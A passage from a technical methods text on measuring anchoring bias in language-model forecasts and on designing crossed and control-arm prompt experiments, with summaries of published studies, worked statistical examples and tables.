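An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchor does. A negative index means they move the other way. Some studies calculate the index from means instead of medians, which makes it more sensitive to a few extreme answers.

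We can't distinguish anchoring from learning by the index alone. If a model gives prior weight $w$ to its own knowledge and the rest to the number in the prompt, the index is $1-w$. An index of 0.36 may be reasonable when the number comes from measured outcomes of similar trials, but the right value is 0 when it comes from a wheel or a ticket machine. The test therefore has to vary a number known to be irrelevant.

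A test for anchoring also needs at least two different numbers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of prompts in which a manager allocates a budget on a scale from 0% to 100%. The prompts were identical except that one first asked, for example, whether the manager intended to allocate more than 87%. With only one such pair, a change in the answer might come from the extra question rather than from its number. Repeating the test with a low number separates the effect of the number from the effect of the question.

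### Hints from a prediction game

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a game in which people predict share prices, temperatures and similar quantities. The control prompt contained one hint, and the other prompts added a second that was either low or high. In a question about the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon, the first hint was the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the second was either Tom's prediction of 60°F or Sally's of 76°F. They ran each version 30 times.

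GPT-4 had an average index of about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study with the same questions. The index differed greatly between two types of hint. In 42 questions, the second hint was a fact, such as a share's lowest or highest price on the previous Tuesday. Dividing the published differences between answers by the differences between hints gives a median of 0.21 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for GPT-4o. In 12 other questions, the second hint was a prediction like Tom's, which Lou and Sun call an expert opinion. The medians for these questions were 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.95 for GPT-4o, so the models usually came close to copying the prediction.

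Both types of hint are relevant to the forecast. Last week's price range helps predict next week's price, and Tom may know something about the weather in Ottawa, so a model that answers 60°F may be relying on his forecast. The high values are therefore better evidence that models rely on forecasts in the prompt than that arbitrary numbers shift their estimates.

Lou and Sun also describe eight questions as having irrelevant hints, but only the first hint in each was irrelevant. For example, one question was about the number of upvotes on an online forum post, and its first hint was the forum's number of subscribers. The low and high hints were the lowest and highest upvote counts of recent posts, which are useful information. In three of the eight questions, GPT-4's answers to the low and high hints differed by nearly as much as the hints themselves. In four others, the high hint led to a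 lower answer than the low hint did.

### Numbers with no connection to the question

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested comparison questions and unrelated numbers separately. In 60 questions, the model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, for instance whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated it. In 40 others, the number appeared in an unrelated remark, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. The table shows how many questions met the study's criteria for anchoring:

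| Model | Comparison question | Unrelated number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% |

A comparison question suggests that its number is a plausible answer, which may be why it had more influence than an unrelated number in all six models. The figures for unrelated numbers may also be too high. Huang and colleagues counted a question if the remark changed the average answer significantly and if answers with and without it differed by more than 20% on average. Neither criterion considers direction, so a shift away from the anchor also counts. Ordinary variation between runs also adds to the measured difference.

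A small shift may also not show in a single answer, so Valencia-Clavijo studied the probabilities of all the answers from 0% to 100%. The six models were small and open, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The prompts resembled the 1974 experiment but asked about other groups of countries. They gave the anchor twice, as the result of a spin or draw and in a comparison question. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each answer, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the expected answer. The expected answer was higher with the higher anchor in 58 of 60 combinations of model and prompt. Both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B, whose shifts ranged from −6 to +53 percentage points. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.2 points, an index of 0.13.

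The study also used Banzhaf values, from game theory, to measure how much the anchor contributed to these probabilities. Here, a Banzhaf value is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to every possible combination of the other parts of the prompt. This contribution often did not match the shift in the expected answer. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor raised the expected answer in all ten prompts but lowered the anchor's average contribution in eight.

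The disagreement probably arises because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers. If an anchor of 65 raises the probability of the answer "70%" and lowers that of "10%", the two changes can cancel out. The shift in the expected answer is better evidence of anchoring, because the average mainly reflects whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely.

Some tests find no anchoring effect, or a reversed one. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 estimate the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols, which it couldn't have memorised. A line of code before the question set a variable to an unrelated number, either between 10 and 29 or between 71 and 90. The mean estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. But they recorded only the most probable answer, so they could have missed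 a small shift in the probabilities.

The effect reversed when the anchor was a solved example, meaning another string with its correct length. The mean estimate was 45.8 after a short string and 42.0 after a long one. The model may have estimated the new string's length relative to the example's, which would lower the estimate after a string of 80 symbols. Solved examples can therefore also shift an estimate away from the numbers they contain.

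### Telling the model to resist

Lou and Sun tried four instructions on the 12 questions with other people's predictions. One called for stepwise reasoning, another for general principles before the answer, a third told the model to ignore the prediction, and the last had it reflect on its answer and correct it. The table gives the median ratio of the difference between answers to the difference between hints, calculated from their published results:

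| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Stepwise reasoning | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Principles first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Reflection | 0.94 | 0.86 |

None of the instructions came close to removing the influence. The instruction to ignore the prediction may have been less effective because it told the model that the hints contained an expert's answer. Its template also asked for principles first, so the effect of the request to ignore the prediction can't be isolated.

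Showing GPT-4 both the low and the high prediction worked better, but only in some cases. In the eight questions where the predictions fell on either side of the control answer, GPT-4's answer was close to the control. In one of the others, both predictions pulled the answer up, from 234,700 to about 453,500. Using this method therefore requires knowing roughly where the unbiased answer lies, which leaves little need for it.

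Huang and colleagues tested similar instructions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully slightly increased the share of questions with anchoring in both. A two-stage routine, in which the model sets a standard for its reasoning before answering, reduced the share for comparison questions from 38% to 19% in Llama and from 43% to 35% in Qwen. But for unrelated numbers, the share rose from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. Longer answers may vary more from run to run, so more questions could exceed the 20% threshold even if the anchor's influence did not increase.

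Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection, partly because the two reasoning models had the least anchoring overall. But GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, showed anchoring on 27% of all questions, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-R1, so general capability could explain much of the difference. The forecasting study by Schoenegger and colleagues included an anti-anchoring prompt, but it can't show whether reasoning reduces anchoring either, because the control prompt contained no anchor.

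### Where the effect arises in the network

Activation patching copies the internal activity of one part of a network from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and measures how the answer changes. Huang and colleagues used it on ten questions for which Llama-3.1-8B had shown anchoring. They describe anchoring as shallow because, in the comparison questions, the anchor affected the answer mainly through layers in the first half of the network, and its effect was generally no larger than that of the words naming the question's subject.

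Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, searched for the individual connections that carry the anchoring effect. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. They tested small Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to follow requests.

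The options cover the range between the two anchors, so dividing the gap between the expected answers by that range gives a rough anchoring index. The index was about 0.25 for the base Qwen model and 0.34 for the tuned one, but only 0.08 and 0.09 for the two Llama models.

Swapping every connection one at a time would take too many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each swap from gradients, which express how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each part. The output in this case was the difference between the scores of the correct option and the option that matched the anchor:

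$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{anchor}}$$

A lower $m$ means the anchor has become a stronger competing answer. To check the ranking of the connections, Owusu and colleagues set only the top ones to their state in the control run and everything else to its state in the anchored run, then measured how much of the lost difference returned. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections restored 92% of the lost difference in the base Qwen model, but only 41% in the tuned Llama model.

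Within each model, the most important connections for low and high anchors overlapped by about two thirds, and the connections found for one direction largely worked for the other. The base and tuned versions overlapped almost as much, but their connections were less interchangeable. Using the tuned model's top 5% of connections lowered recovery in the base Qwen model from 92% to 29%. A fix that targets particular connections might therefore stop working after further training. The effect was concentrated in earlier layers in Llama and in the middle and later layers in Qwen, so anchoring isn't shallow in every model.

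The anchor was always one of the nine options, so part of the effect may come from the model choosing the option that matches the anchor, rather than from the anchor's size. A slot-machine number that is not among the options would test this. With nine options, the tuned Qwen model's answers moved in the predicted direction for both anchors on 66% of questions, but with two options this happened on only 2%, and high anchors lowered the expected answer.

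Confidence seems to offer some protection against anchoring. Owusu and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. The arithmetic of probabilities would produce this pattern. If an anchor triples the odds of an answer, an answer that had a 50% chance rises to 75%, but one that had a 1% chance rises only to about 3%. Forecasts are more susceptible to anchoring than well-known facts because the model usually gives several answers a substantial chance.

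### Incidental numbers in a forecasting prompt

Many forecasting prompts contain numbers not meant as evidence, such as a sample answer that shows the format, the endpoints of a scale or a base rate that only illustrates a method. None of these experiments varied such numbers. But the models followed predictions about the answer much more closely than they followed numbers from a slot machine, so an incidental number probably biases a forecast more if it looks like a plausible answer.

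The closest evidence from newer models comes from proofreading. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models look for errors in 123 passages and told them that there were exactly two more or two fewer errors than there were. When the stated number was four higher, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported that error and five that did not exist. Yang points out that the models may have been following an instruction rather than anchoring, because the prompt stated the number as a fact, but a user who includes a number by accident gets a wrong answer either way.

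A format sample such as "Reply in this form: 35%" has the right unit and could be mistaken for a typical answer. A placeholder such as "NN%" specifies the format without suggesting a size.

Scale endpoints are harder to remove, and they can carry information. If the clinic requests a number between 0 and 10 percentage points, a model may reasonably infer that larger effects are implausible. Probabilities have fixed endpoints, but the user chooses the endpoints for an effect size. Leaving those out is safest, or at least keeping them the same in all the prompts being compared.

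An illustrative base rate is probably the riskiest of the three. "If 30% of similar schemes succeed, start from 30%" is meant to explain a method, but a model can easily treat the 30% as data. In a comparison of prompts, any resulting shift in the forecast would look like an effect of the stepwise framework. The instruction works just as well without a number, as in "Start from the share of similar schemes that succeed."

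Users who need to keep a number in the prompt can measure its influence by changing it. Suppose the clinic's median forecast is 5 with a format sample of 2 and 9 with a sample of 40. The index is only 4 divided by 38, or about 0.11, but the forecast has almost doubled. Repeating the request wouldn't reveal this, because every run would contain the same anchor.

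## Experiments that separate the reasoning steps from the examples

When a prompt has both a stepwise framework and calibration examples, either part can change the forecast, and one part can change how well the other works. To separate these effects, a researcher runs four prompts on the same questions: the control prompt, the framework alone, the examples alone, and both together. The researcher runs each prompt several times per question to avoid mistaking variation between runs for an effect of the prompt.

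### The crossed design

Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial design. Suppose it gives these mean predictions, in percentage points, for a set of trials like the clinic's (the numbers are invented):

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 8 | 4 |
| Framework | 6 | 3.5 |

The framework lowers the mean prediction by 2 points when used alone and by 0.5 points when the prompt also includes the examples. The examples lower it by 4 points alone and by 2.5 points with the framework. Each component's main effect is the average of its two changes, which is −1.25 points for the framework and −3.25 points for the examples.

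The interaction is the gap between the combined prompt's result and the sum of the separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this definition for a factorial test of prompt instructions. With $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_E$ for the effects of the framework and the examples on their own, it gives

$$\text{interaction} = y_{\text{both}} - (y_{\text{neither}} + \Delta_F + \Delta_E) = 3.5 - (8 - 2 - 4) = +1.5$$

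The combined prediction is 1.5 points higher than the separate effects imply. The effects of the reasoning steps and the examples overlap, so each lowers the prediction less when the other is also in the prompt.

A researcher who runs only the control and the combined prompt sees a drop from 8 to 3.5 but can't tell how much of it comes from the reasoning steps and how much from the examples. If the reasoning steps are the new idea, they will probably get the credit for all 4.5 points, although the examples alone achieve 4 of them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) calls effects "aliased" when a set of comparisons can't separate them. That study tested five changes to the design and training of small language models, and accepted some aliasing so that it could run only 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Reasoning steps and examples have only four combinations, so there is little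 reason to skip any.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the framework always multiplied the prediction by 0.75, it would lower 8 to 6 and 4 to 3. The formula would give an interaction of +1, even though the proportional effect is the same in both cases. In the invented example, only the remaining 0.5 reflects the framework's weaker proportional effect when the prompt also contains the examples. Taking logarithms first avoids this problem for effect sizes and prices, and converting to log odds avoids it for probabilities.

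Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If each of the four means has a standard error of $s$ and the errors are independent, a main effect has a standard error of $s$ and the interaction has a standard error of $2s$. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 1 point would detect an interaction of 1.5 points only slightly more than half the time.

### Control arms for the examples and the framework

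The crossed design shows which part of the prompt changes the forecast, but not what in that part causes the change. Further versions of the prompt, called control arms, test this by changing one element at a time. Suppose one of the clinic's examples includes reasoning: "A phone call about flu vaccination raised uptake by 4 percentage points. Most patients had already made up their minds, so the call mainly helped those who had forgotten."

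| Control arm | Change to the clinic's prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes without reasoning | Keep only the first sentence of the example | Whether the example's reasoning matters |
| Reasoning without the outcome | Describe the phone call and keep the second sentence, but leave out the 4 points | Whether the example's value matters |
| Mismatched reasoning and outcomes | Swap the outcomes between examples | Whether the model uses the link between the two |
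| Neutral text | Replace the framework's steps with an equally long description of the waiting room | Whether the content of the steps matters |
| Doubled outcomes | Change 4 points to 8, and double every other example outcome | How closely the forecast follows the scale of the examples |

Hiding an example's outcome fails if the reasoning still reveals it, for instance by ending with "so the call added only a few points". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a related problem in studies that corrupt a chain of reasoning to see which steps matter. The chains ended with an explicit line such as "The answer is X", and the open models tested tended to give the answer in that line. In a small Qwen model, removing the line while keeping all the reasoning made the answers nearly 20 times less sensitive to corruption near the end of the chain. Mismatching reasoning and outcomes works best when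 the outcomes are swapped between examples, because their average stays the same and a change in their scale can't explain a change in the forecast.

Neutral text is a necessary control because a longer prompt can change the answers whatever the added text says. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) therefore treated length as a separate factor in an experiment on prompts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with long and short versions and eight independent responses to every prompt. Neutral text controls for the length of the prompt but not for the length of the written reasoning, because it doesn't lead the model to write more before it answers. To test the effect of that length, a researcher has to replace the reasoning itself. A plain request to think before answering is another useful control because it separates the effect of the particular steps from the effect of reasoning in general.

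The examples must also have the same format in every arm. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave small models the same two solved examples either in the prompt, before a school science question, or as earlier turns of a conversation. Llama-3.2-3B answered 88% of the questions correctly without examples, 78% with examples in the prompt and 90% with examples as conversation turns. With a different wording, the score for examples in the prompt fell to 37%, while the other two hardly changed. Falcon3-3B scored between 86% and 88% in all cases. An experiment with only one format could therefore have found that examples help, harm or make no difference, depending on the format and the model.

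Examples with reasoning can also change how the model reasons, so the first control arm is especially useful. *ReJump* (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 up to three worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics problems, this changed how the models checked and revised their work more than how they divided up the problem. Part of the effect of such examples on a forecast may therefore come from the reasoning they prompt rather than the outcomes they contain.

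### How strongly the forecast follows the examples' scale

The arm with doubled outcomes gives a single number for the influence of the examples' scale:

$$\text{response} = \log_2 \frac{\text{mean forecast with doubled outcomes}}{\text{mean forecast with original outcomes}}$$

A response of 0 means the forecast did not change when the examples' values doubled, and a response of 1 means it doubled too, so the model copied their scale. If the combined prompt's mean prediction rises from 3.5 to 6.3, the response is $\log_2 1.8$, or about 0.85.

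If the forecast is a weighted average of the model's own estimate and the examples' mean, the examples contributed 2.8 of the original 3.5 points, or 80%, because doubling their outcomes added 2.8 points. The model's own estimate contributed the other 0.7. Unlike the estimate of prior weight from the control forecast, this calculation doesn't require knowing what the model would have predicted without examples.

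A forecast should follow the measured outcomes of similar trials, so a high response isn't a fault in itself. To test whether the model is learning from the examples or anchoring on their numbers, a researcher can double the numbers in examples unrelated to the question, such as the lengths of bridges. If the model isn't anchoring, the response should be close to 0.

A low response is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a lot about the subject in training, or the doubled outcomes may be implausibly large. Halving the outcomes as well helps to distinguish the two. If halving gives a response of −0.9 and doubling only +0.4, the response to doubling is probably low because the larger values are implausible. Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training would also test how well it follows that instruction.

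The formula needs some care in use:

- Any figures in the examples' reasoning that refer to the outcome must double too, or the examples will contradict themselves.
- The two mean forecasts must have the same sign and shouldn't be close to zero.
- Probabilities can't always double, so the test should double their odds. An example answer of 60%, or odds of 1.5, becomes 75%, or odds of 3, and the response compares the odds of the forecasts.

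Running the doubled examples with and without the framework also shows whether the framework makes the model depend less on the examples. If the response were 0.85 with the framework and 0.95 without it, the framework would barely reduce the effect of an unrepresentative selection of examples.

### Crossed experiments on ratings and confidence

Few published experiments test all four combinations: reasoning steps alone, examples alone, both, and neither. Schoenegger and colleagues' first forecasting experiment tested frameworks and few-shot examples separately, so it can't show whether one changes the effect of the other. Mühlenbernd's four prompts for rating speakers do cover all four combinations.

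*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) reports a larger crossed experiment. Open models rated the difficulty of texts on scales with 3 to 13 levels, such as school grades. The experiment varied whether the model reasoned before answering and how many examples per level the prompt contained, from zero to three. The first example per level raised the rank correlation with the human-assigned levels by 0.080 without reasoning, but by only 0.016 in models with built-in reasoning. Only some of the models have built-in reasoning, so differences between models may explain part of this gap.

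Reasoning could largely replace an example for putting texts in order, but much less for placing them on the scale. On measures of how often and how closely the models hit the actual level, the first example helped only about 1.3 times as much without reasoning as with it. Qwen3.5-9B was tested on news articles rewritten for different school grades. When it answered without reasoning, three examples per grade barely changed how well it ordered the articles, with rank correlation going from 0.679 to 0.681. But they brought its answers much closer to the true grades. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.341 to 0.675.

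Built-in reasoning helped more than a stepwise framework, raising the rank correlation by 0.136 on average. When Thieffry and Martinc prompted models without built-in reasoning to write an analysis first, the correlation rose by only 0.006 and the weighted kappa fell by 0.027.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, for example in medicine or public health. The models answered yes or no and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Four of the five prompts form a crossed design, with or without a request for brief reasoning and with or without five solved examples. This is the share of true causal links that Llama-3.3-70B found, averaged over six sets of variables:

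| | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16% | 65% |
| Brief reasoning | 84% | 84% |

The examples raised the share by 49 points on their own, but added nothing when the prompt also asked for reasoning. Some interaction was inevitable, because adding the separate effects would give 133%, and a share cannot exceed 100%. But the combined effect is far smaller than the sum of the separate effects even in log odds, which have no upper limit. If the experiment had included only the first and last prompts, part of the improvement would have been attributed to the examples, even though the request for reasoning produced the same improvement alone.

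The combined prompt found more of the true links, but the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right fell from 30% with the plain prompt to 17%, because both the reasoning steps and the examples made the model say yes more often. Three of the five examples had the answer yes, although only a small fraction of the pairs in the test were true links. Testing a set of examples with yes and no answers in realistic proportions would show whether this mix caused part of the shift. Not every model found more links with the combined prompt. Gemma-4-31B found 84% of them with either prompt.

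The effect of requesting reasoning on stated confidence can also depend on whether the prompt includes examples. On the largest set of variables, the request cut the small Gemma-4-E4B's calibration error from 0.499 to 0.040 without examples, but only from 0.502 to 0.465 with examples (Kumar and colleagues square the gaps before averaging them). Even in the best case, the AUROC was 0.38, so wrong answers tended to carry higher confidence than right ones. Reasoning had brought confidence to about the right level overall, but had not made it useful for finding errors.

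### Examples with corrupted reasoning

Researchers have used mismatched and invalid reasoning in examples since 2022, mostly to find out why chain-of-thought prompting works. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed one ingredient of the examples at a time, with Google's PaLM-62B as the main model. One arm put errors into the reasoning pattern, such as "5 + 3 = 7" in a word problem. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly:

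| Task | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 10.1% | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Sports | 71.1% | 93.7% | 46.0% |

Errors in the examples hardly mattered in three of the four tasks. The exception was the sports task, in which the model judged whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. The example reasoning compared the athlete's sport with the sport of the activity in the sentence. When the examples named a wrong sport, their reasoning no longer supported their answers, and the model did slightly worse than chance. This suggests it had learned something false from the examples.

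Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, made more drastic changes. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42, brings in a 6 from nowhere and still ends with the correct answer of 39. Other arms put the steps in the wrong order or made the reasoning about different people, objects and numbers. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5. The table gives its accuracy on 800 word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, on 125 factual questions that require two steps:

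| Reasoning in the examples | Word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Wrong order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 23.9 |

When given invalid examples, the model still mostly produced valid reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that it could already reason and that the examples mainly showed what an answer should look like. They emphasize that invalid reasoning kept over 80% of the performance. On word problems, it kept 73% of the gain over the score without reasoning.

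Their own counts show a systematic difference between valid and invalid reasoning, though they see little sign of one. The two prompts gave different results on 196 word problems, with the valid examples leading to the right answer on 134 and the invalid ones on 62. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance if validity made no difference, so the invalid reasoning did modest harm to this model's accuracy.

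The effect of invalid examples seems to have shrunk in the next generation of models. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid word-problem examples with ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found that their performance barely changed.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* and replaced every word of the examples with "XXX". In most settings, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems didn't drop much, especially for the largest model, with 72 billion parameters. Examples did help older or weaker models such as Llama-2-7B. Part of the apparent benefit of examples in earlier tests came from a scoring error. Common scoring programs took the last number in the response as the answer, which often failed when the model had no example of the expected format. After Cheng and colleagues corrected this, prompts without examples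 usually did at least as well as prompts with them. A forecasting experiment can go wrong in the same way if the program that extracts the forecast reads some formats more reliably than others.

Llama-3.1-8B got nearly the same number of GSM8K problems wrong with eight examples in the prompt as with none, but they were often different problems. It got 91 wrong with both prompts, 92 only without examples, and 91 only with them. Comparing the answers question by question shows these differences, but each prompt would have to be run several times to tell how many came from the examples and how many from chance.

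The number of examples also matters. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters respond to examples whose reasoning and final answer don't match. Some examples had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and others had a correct answer but wrong reasoning, such as swapped plus and minus signs. With four or five examples, neither kind of mismatch made much difference. With 40, each roughly halved accuracy on word problems and date questions. On a yes-or-no task about whether a coin ends up heads, wrong answers in the examples did the most damage because the model learned to give the opposite answer, while wrong reasoning did little harm.

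*MIR-Bench* (2025) found 15 models fairly robust to wrong examples in prompts with 64 to 1,024 examples, which seems to contradict this. Between 1 in 64 and 3 in 4 of those examples were wrong, and the correct ones all followed the same rule, whereas Yang and colleagues corrupted the whole set. A few errors among many calibration examples are probably less harmful than an error that affects all of them, such as outcomes in the wrong unit.

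None of these studies tested numerical forecasts. Many of the answers were numbers, but the answer to one word problem doesn't help predict the answer to the next, so the model couldn't learn from the examples how large its answer should be. The studies counted how many answers were exactly right, which doesn't show whether the wrong ones were too large or too small. Nafar and colleagues randomized the outcomes in examples for numerical prediction, but those examples had no reasoning steps to corrupt.

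These results may not carry over to forecasts. A model can solve a word problem without help and ignore bad reasoning in the examples, but it can't calculate the effect of a reminder scheme. It may have to learn from the examples that "most patients had already made up their minds" goes with a small effect. In this respect, forecasting resembles the sports task, where corrupted reasoning reduced performance the most. An experiment could test this with calibration examples whose reasoning doesn't match their effect sizes.

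### Questions, runs and corrections

The outcomes must not be in the model's training data. Schoenegger and colleagues used questions that resolved after the training data ended, and the equivalent for effect sizes is a trial whose results became public only after that date. A model that has memorized the result repeats it under every prompt, so the framework and the examples will both seem to have no effect, and the response to doubled outcomes will be close to 0. Web search can cause the same problem, so it has to be off or limited to pages published before the results.

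Many runs of a few questions are no substitute for many questions. The effect of a framework differs from question to question, and repeating a question doesn't reduce that variation. With $Q$ questions and $R$ runs of each prompt per question, the standard error of the mean difference between two prompts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{QR}}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between questions, and $\sigma_r$ is that of the noise in the difference between two single runs. If they are 3 and 4 percentage points, the standard errors are:

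| Questions | Runs per prompt | Total requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.35 |

Asking 200 questions once gives a more precise result than asking 50 questions 100 times, with a twenty-fifth as many runs. A few runs per question are still useful for measuring the noise. Treating all 5,000 pairs of runs in the third row as independent would give a standard error of 0.07, which is six times too small. Averaging the runs for each question first, and then comparing the prompts question by question, avoids this mistake.

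Comparing settings question by question also removes differences in difficulty. Bansal and colleagues varied how much their models reasoned before predicting the results of machine-learning experiments. From the lowest to the highest setting, $R^2$ rose from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5. The error bars for the two settings overlap, but the models predicted the same ideas at both. When Bansal and colleagues compared the settings on that basis, they found a reliable gain for GPT-6 Astra, while the evidence for Opus 5.5 fell just short. The true uncertainty is probably larger than reported, because they calculated it by resampling single ideas, many of which build on one another and all of which belong to eight tasks. They also tested more context, but separately from the reasoning setting, so the results don't show whether the effects of context and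 reasoning overlap.

A result from one set of examples may not hold for another, so an experiment should vary the set between questions or runs. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes a method that varies the examples when predicting the outcomes of trial participants. It draws many sets for each participant and averages the predictions, which multiplies the number of requests by the number of sets.

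Noise between runs can be larger than the effect of a prompt, even at a temperature of zero. Thieffry and Martinc ran their best configuration twice on the same 567 texts, changing the hardware and the limit on text length between runs. Without examples, 11% of the ratings changed. With one example per level, 23% changed and the rank correlation moved by 0.122, more than the first example had added on average in any condition. They suspect that tiny numerical differences grew over hundreds of reasoning tokens, although an unrecorded change in the prompt could also be responsible.

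A design with four cells and five control arms allows many comparisons, so the researcher should name the main ones in advance and correct for their number. The correction also has to suit the amount of data. Kumar and colleagues compared four ways of measuring confidence on six datasets and found no significant differences after a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With six datasets, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 2/64, or 0.03125. Four methods make six pairs, so no corrected value could fall below 6 × 0.03125 = 0.1875, the lowest they found, and even a very large difference could not have been significant.

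Choosing the best of many prompts creates a further bias, because chance usually contributes to the best score. If all 37 variants in Schoenegger and colleagues' first experiment had been as good as the control, the best would still have seemed better by roughly 0.01 on the Brier score. In the main analysis, the best variant improved the score by an estimated 0.014, which is not much more. The problem grows quickly when prompts are built from components, because these can be combined in many ways. *TCARD* (2026), which proposes a way to screen prompt components with few runs, considers prompts that use three of 15 optional components, which gives 455 possible prompts.

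The remedy is to test the chosen configuration on a second set of questions that played no part in the choice. Thieffry and Martinc compared 160 configurations on samples of texts, and the best had a mean rank correlation of 0.772. On the complete collections, its mean correlation was 0.694. Some of the drop comes from the different mix of texts, since the samples had about the same number from each level. But for one of the four collections, the sample was the whole collection, and the correlation still fell from about 0.64 to 0.51 on the same texts.

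## Removing or replacing the written reasoning

A crossed experiment may show that a stepwise framework raises the clinic's forecast from 5 to 11 percentage points, but it doesn't show whether the increase comes from the instruction itself or from the reasoning the model writes in response. Researchers can separate these two effects by removing, swapping or editing the written reasoning while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

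### Splitting the shift into two parts

Let $Y(a, R(b))$ be the forecast under prompt $a$ when the model has in front of it the reasoning it wrote under prompt $b$. The control prompt is 0 and the framework is 1. The total shift is then the sum of a part that runs through the text and a direct part:

$$\text{through the text} = Y(1,R(1)) - Y(1,R(0))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(1,R(0)) - Y(0,R(0))$$

Suppose the clinic's mean forecasts are as follows (the numbers are invented):

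| | Reasoning from the control prompt | Reasoning from the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Control prompt | 5 | 8 |
| Framework | 7 | 11 |

The written reasoning accounts for 11 − 7 = 4 points of the rise, and the prompt's direct effect accounts for 7 − 5 = 2. To fill in such a table, a researcher saves perhaps 20 pieces of reasoning from each prompt, pastes each piece after each of the two prompts separately, and averages the forecasts for each combination. If the model writes no reasoning under the control prompt, $R(0)$ is empty, and $Y(1,R(0))$ is the model's answer when it sees the framework but must answer immediately.

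The size of each part depends on the order of subtraction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) measures the effect of the reasoning text under the original prompt, which here gives 8 − 5 = 3 points. Adding the direct part of 2 gives 5 points, one less than the total of 6. The remaining point is the interaction between the framework and its reasoning. Readers can calculate either version if all four means are published.

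The split rests on several assumptions:

- The reasoning must stop before it states a forecast, or the model can simply copy that number and the text will seem to explain everything.
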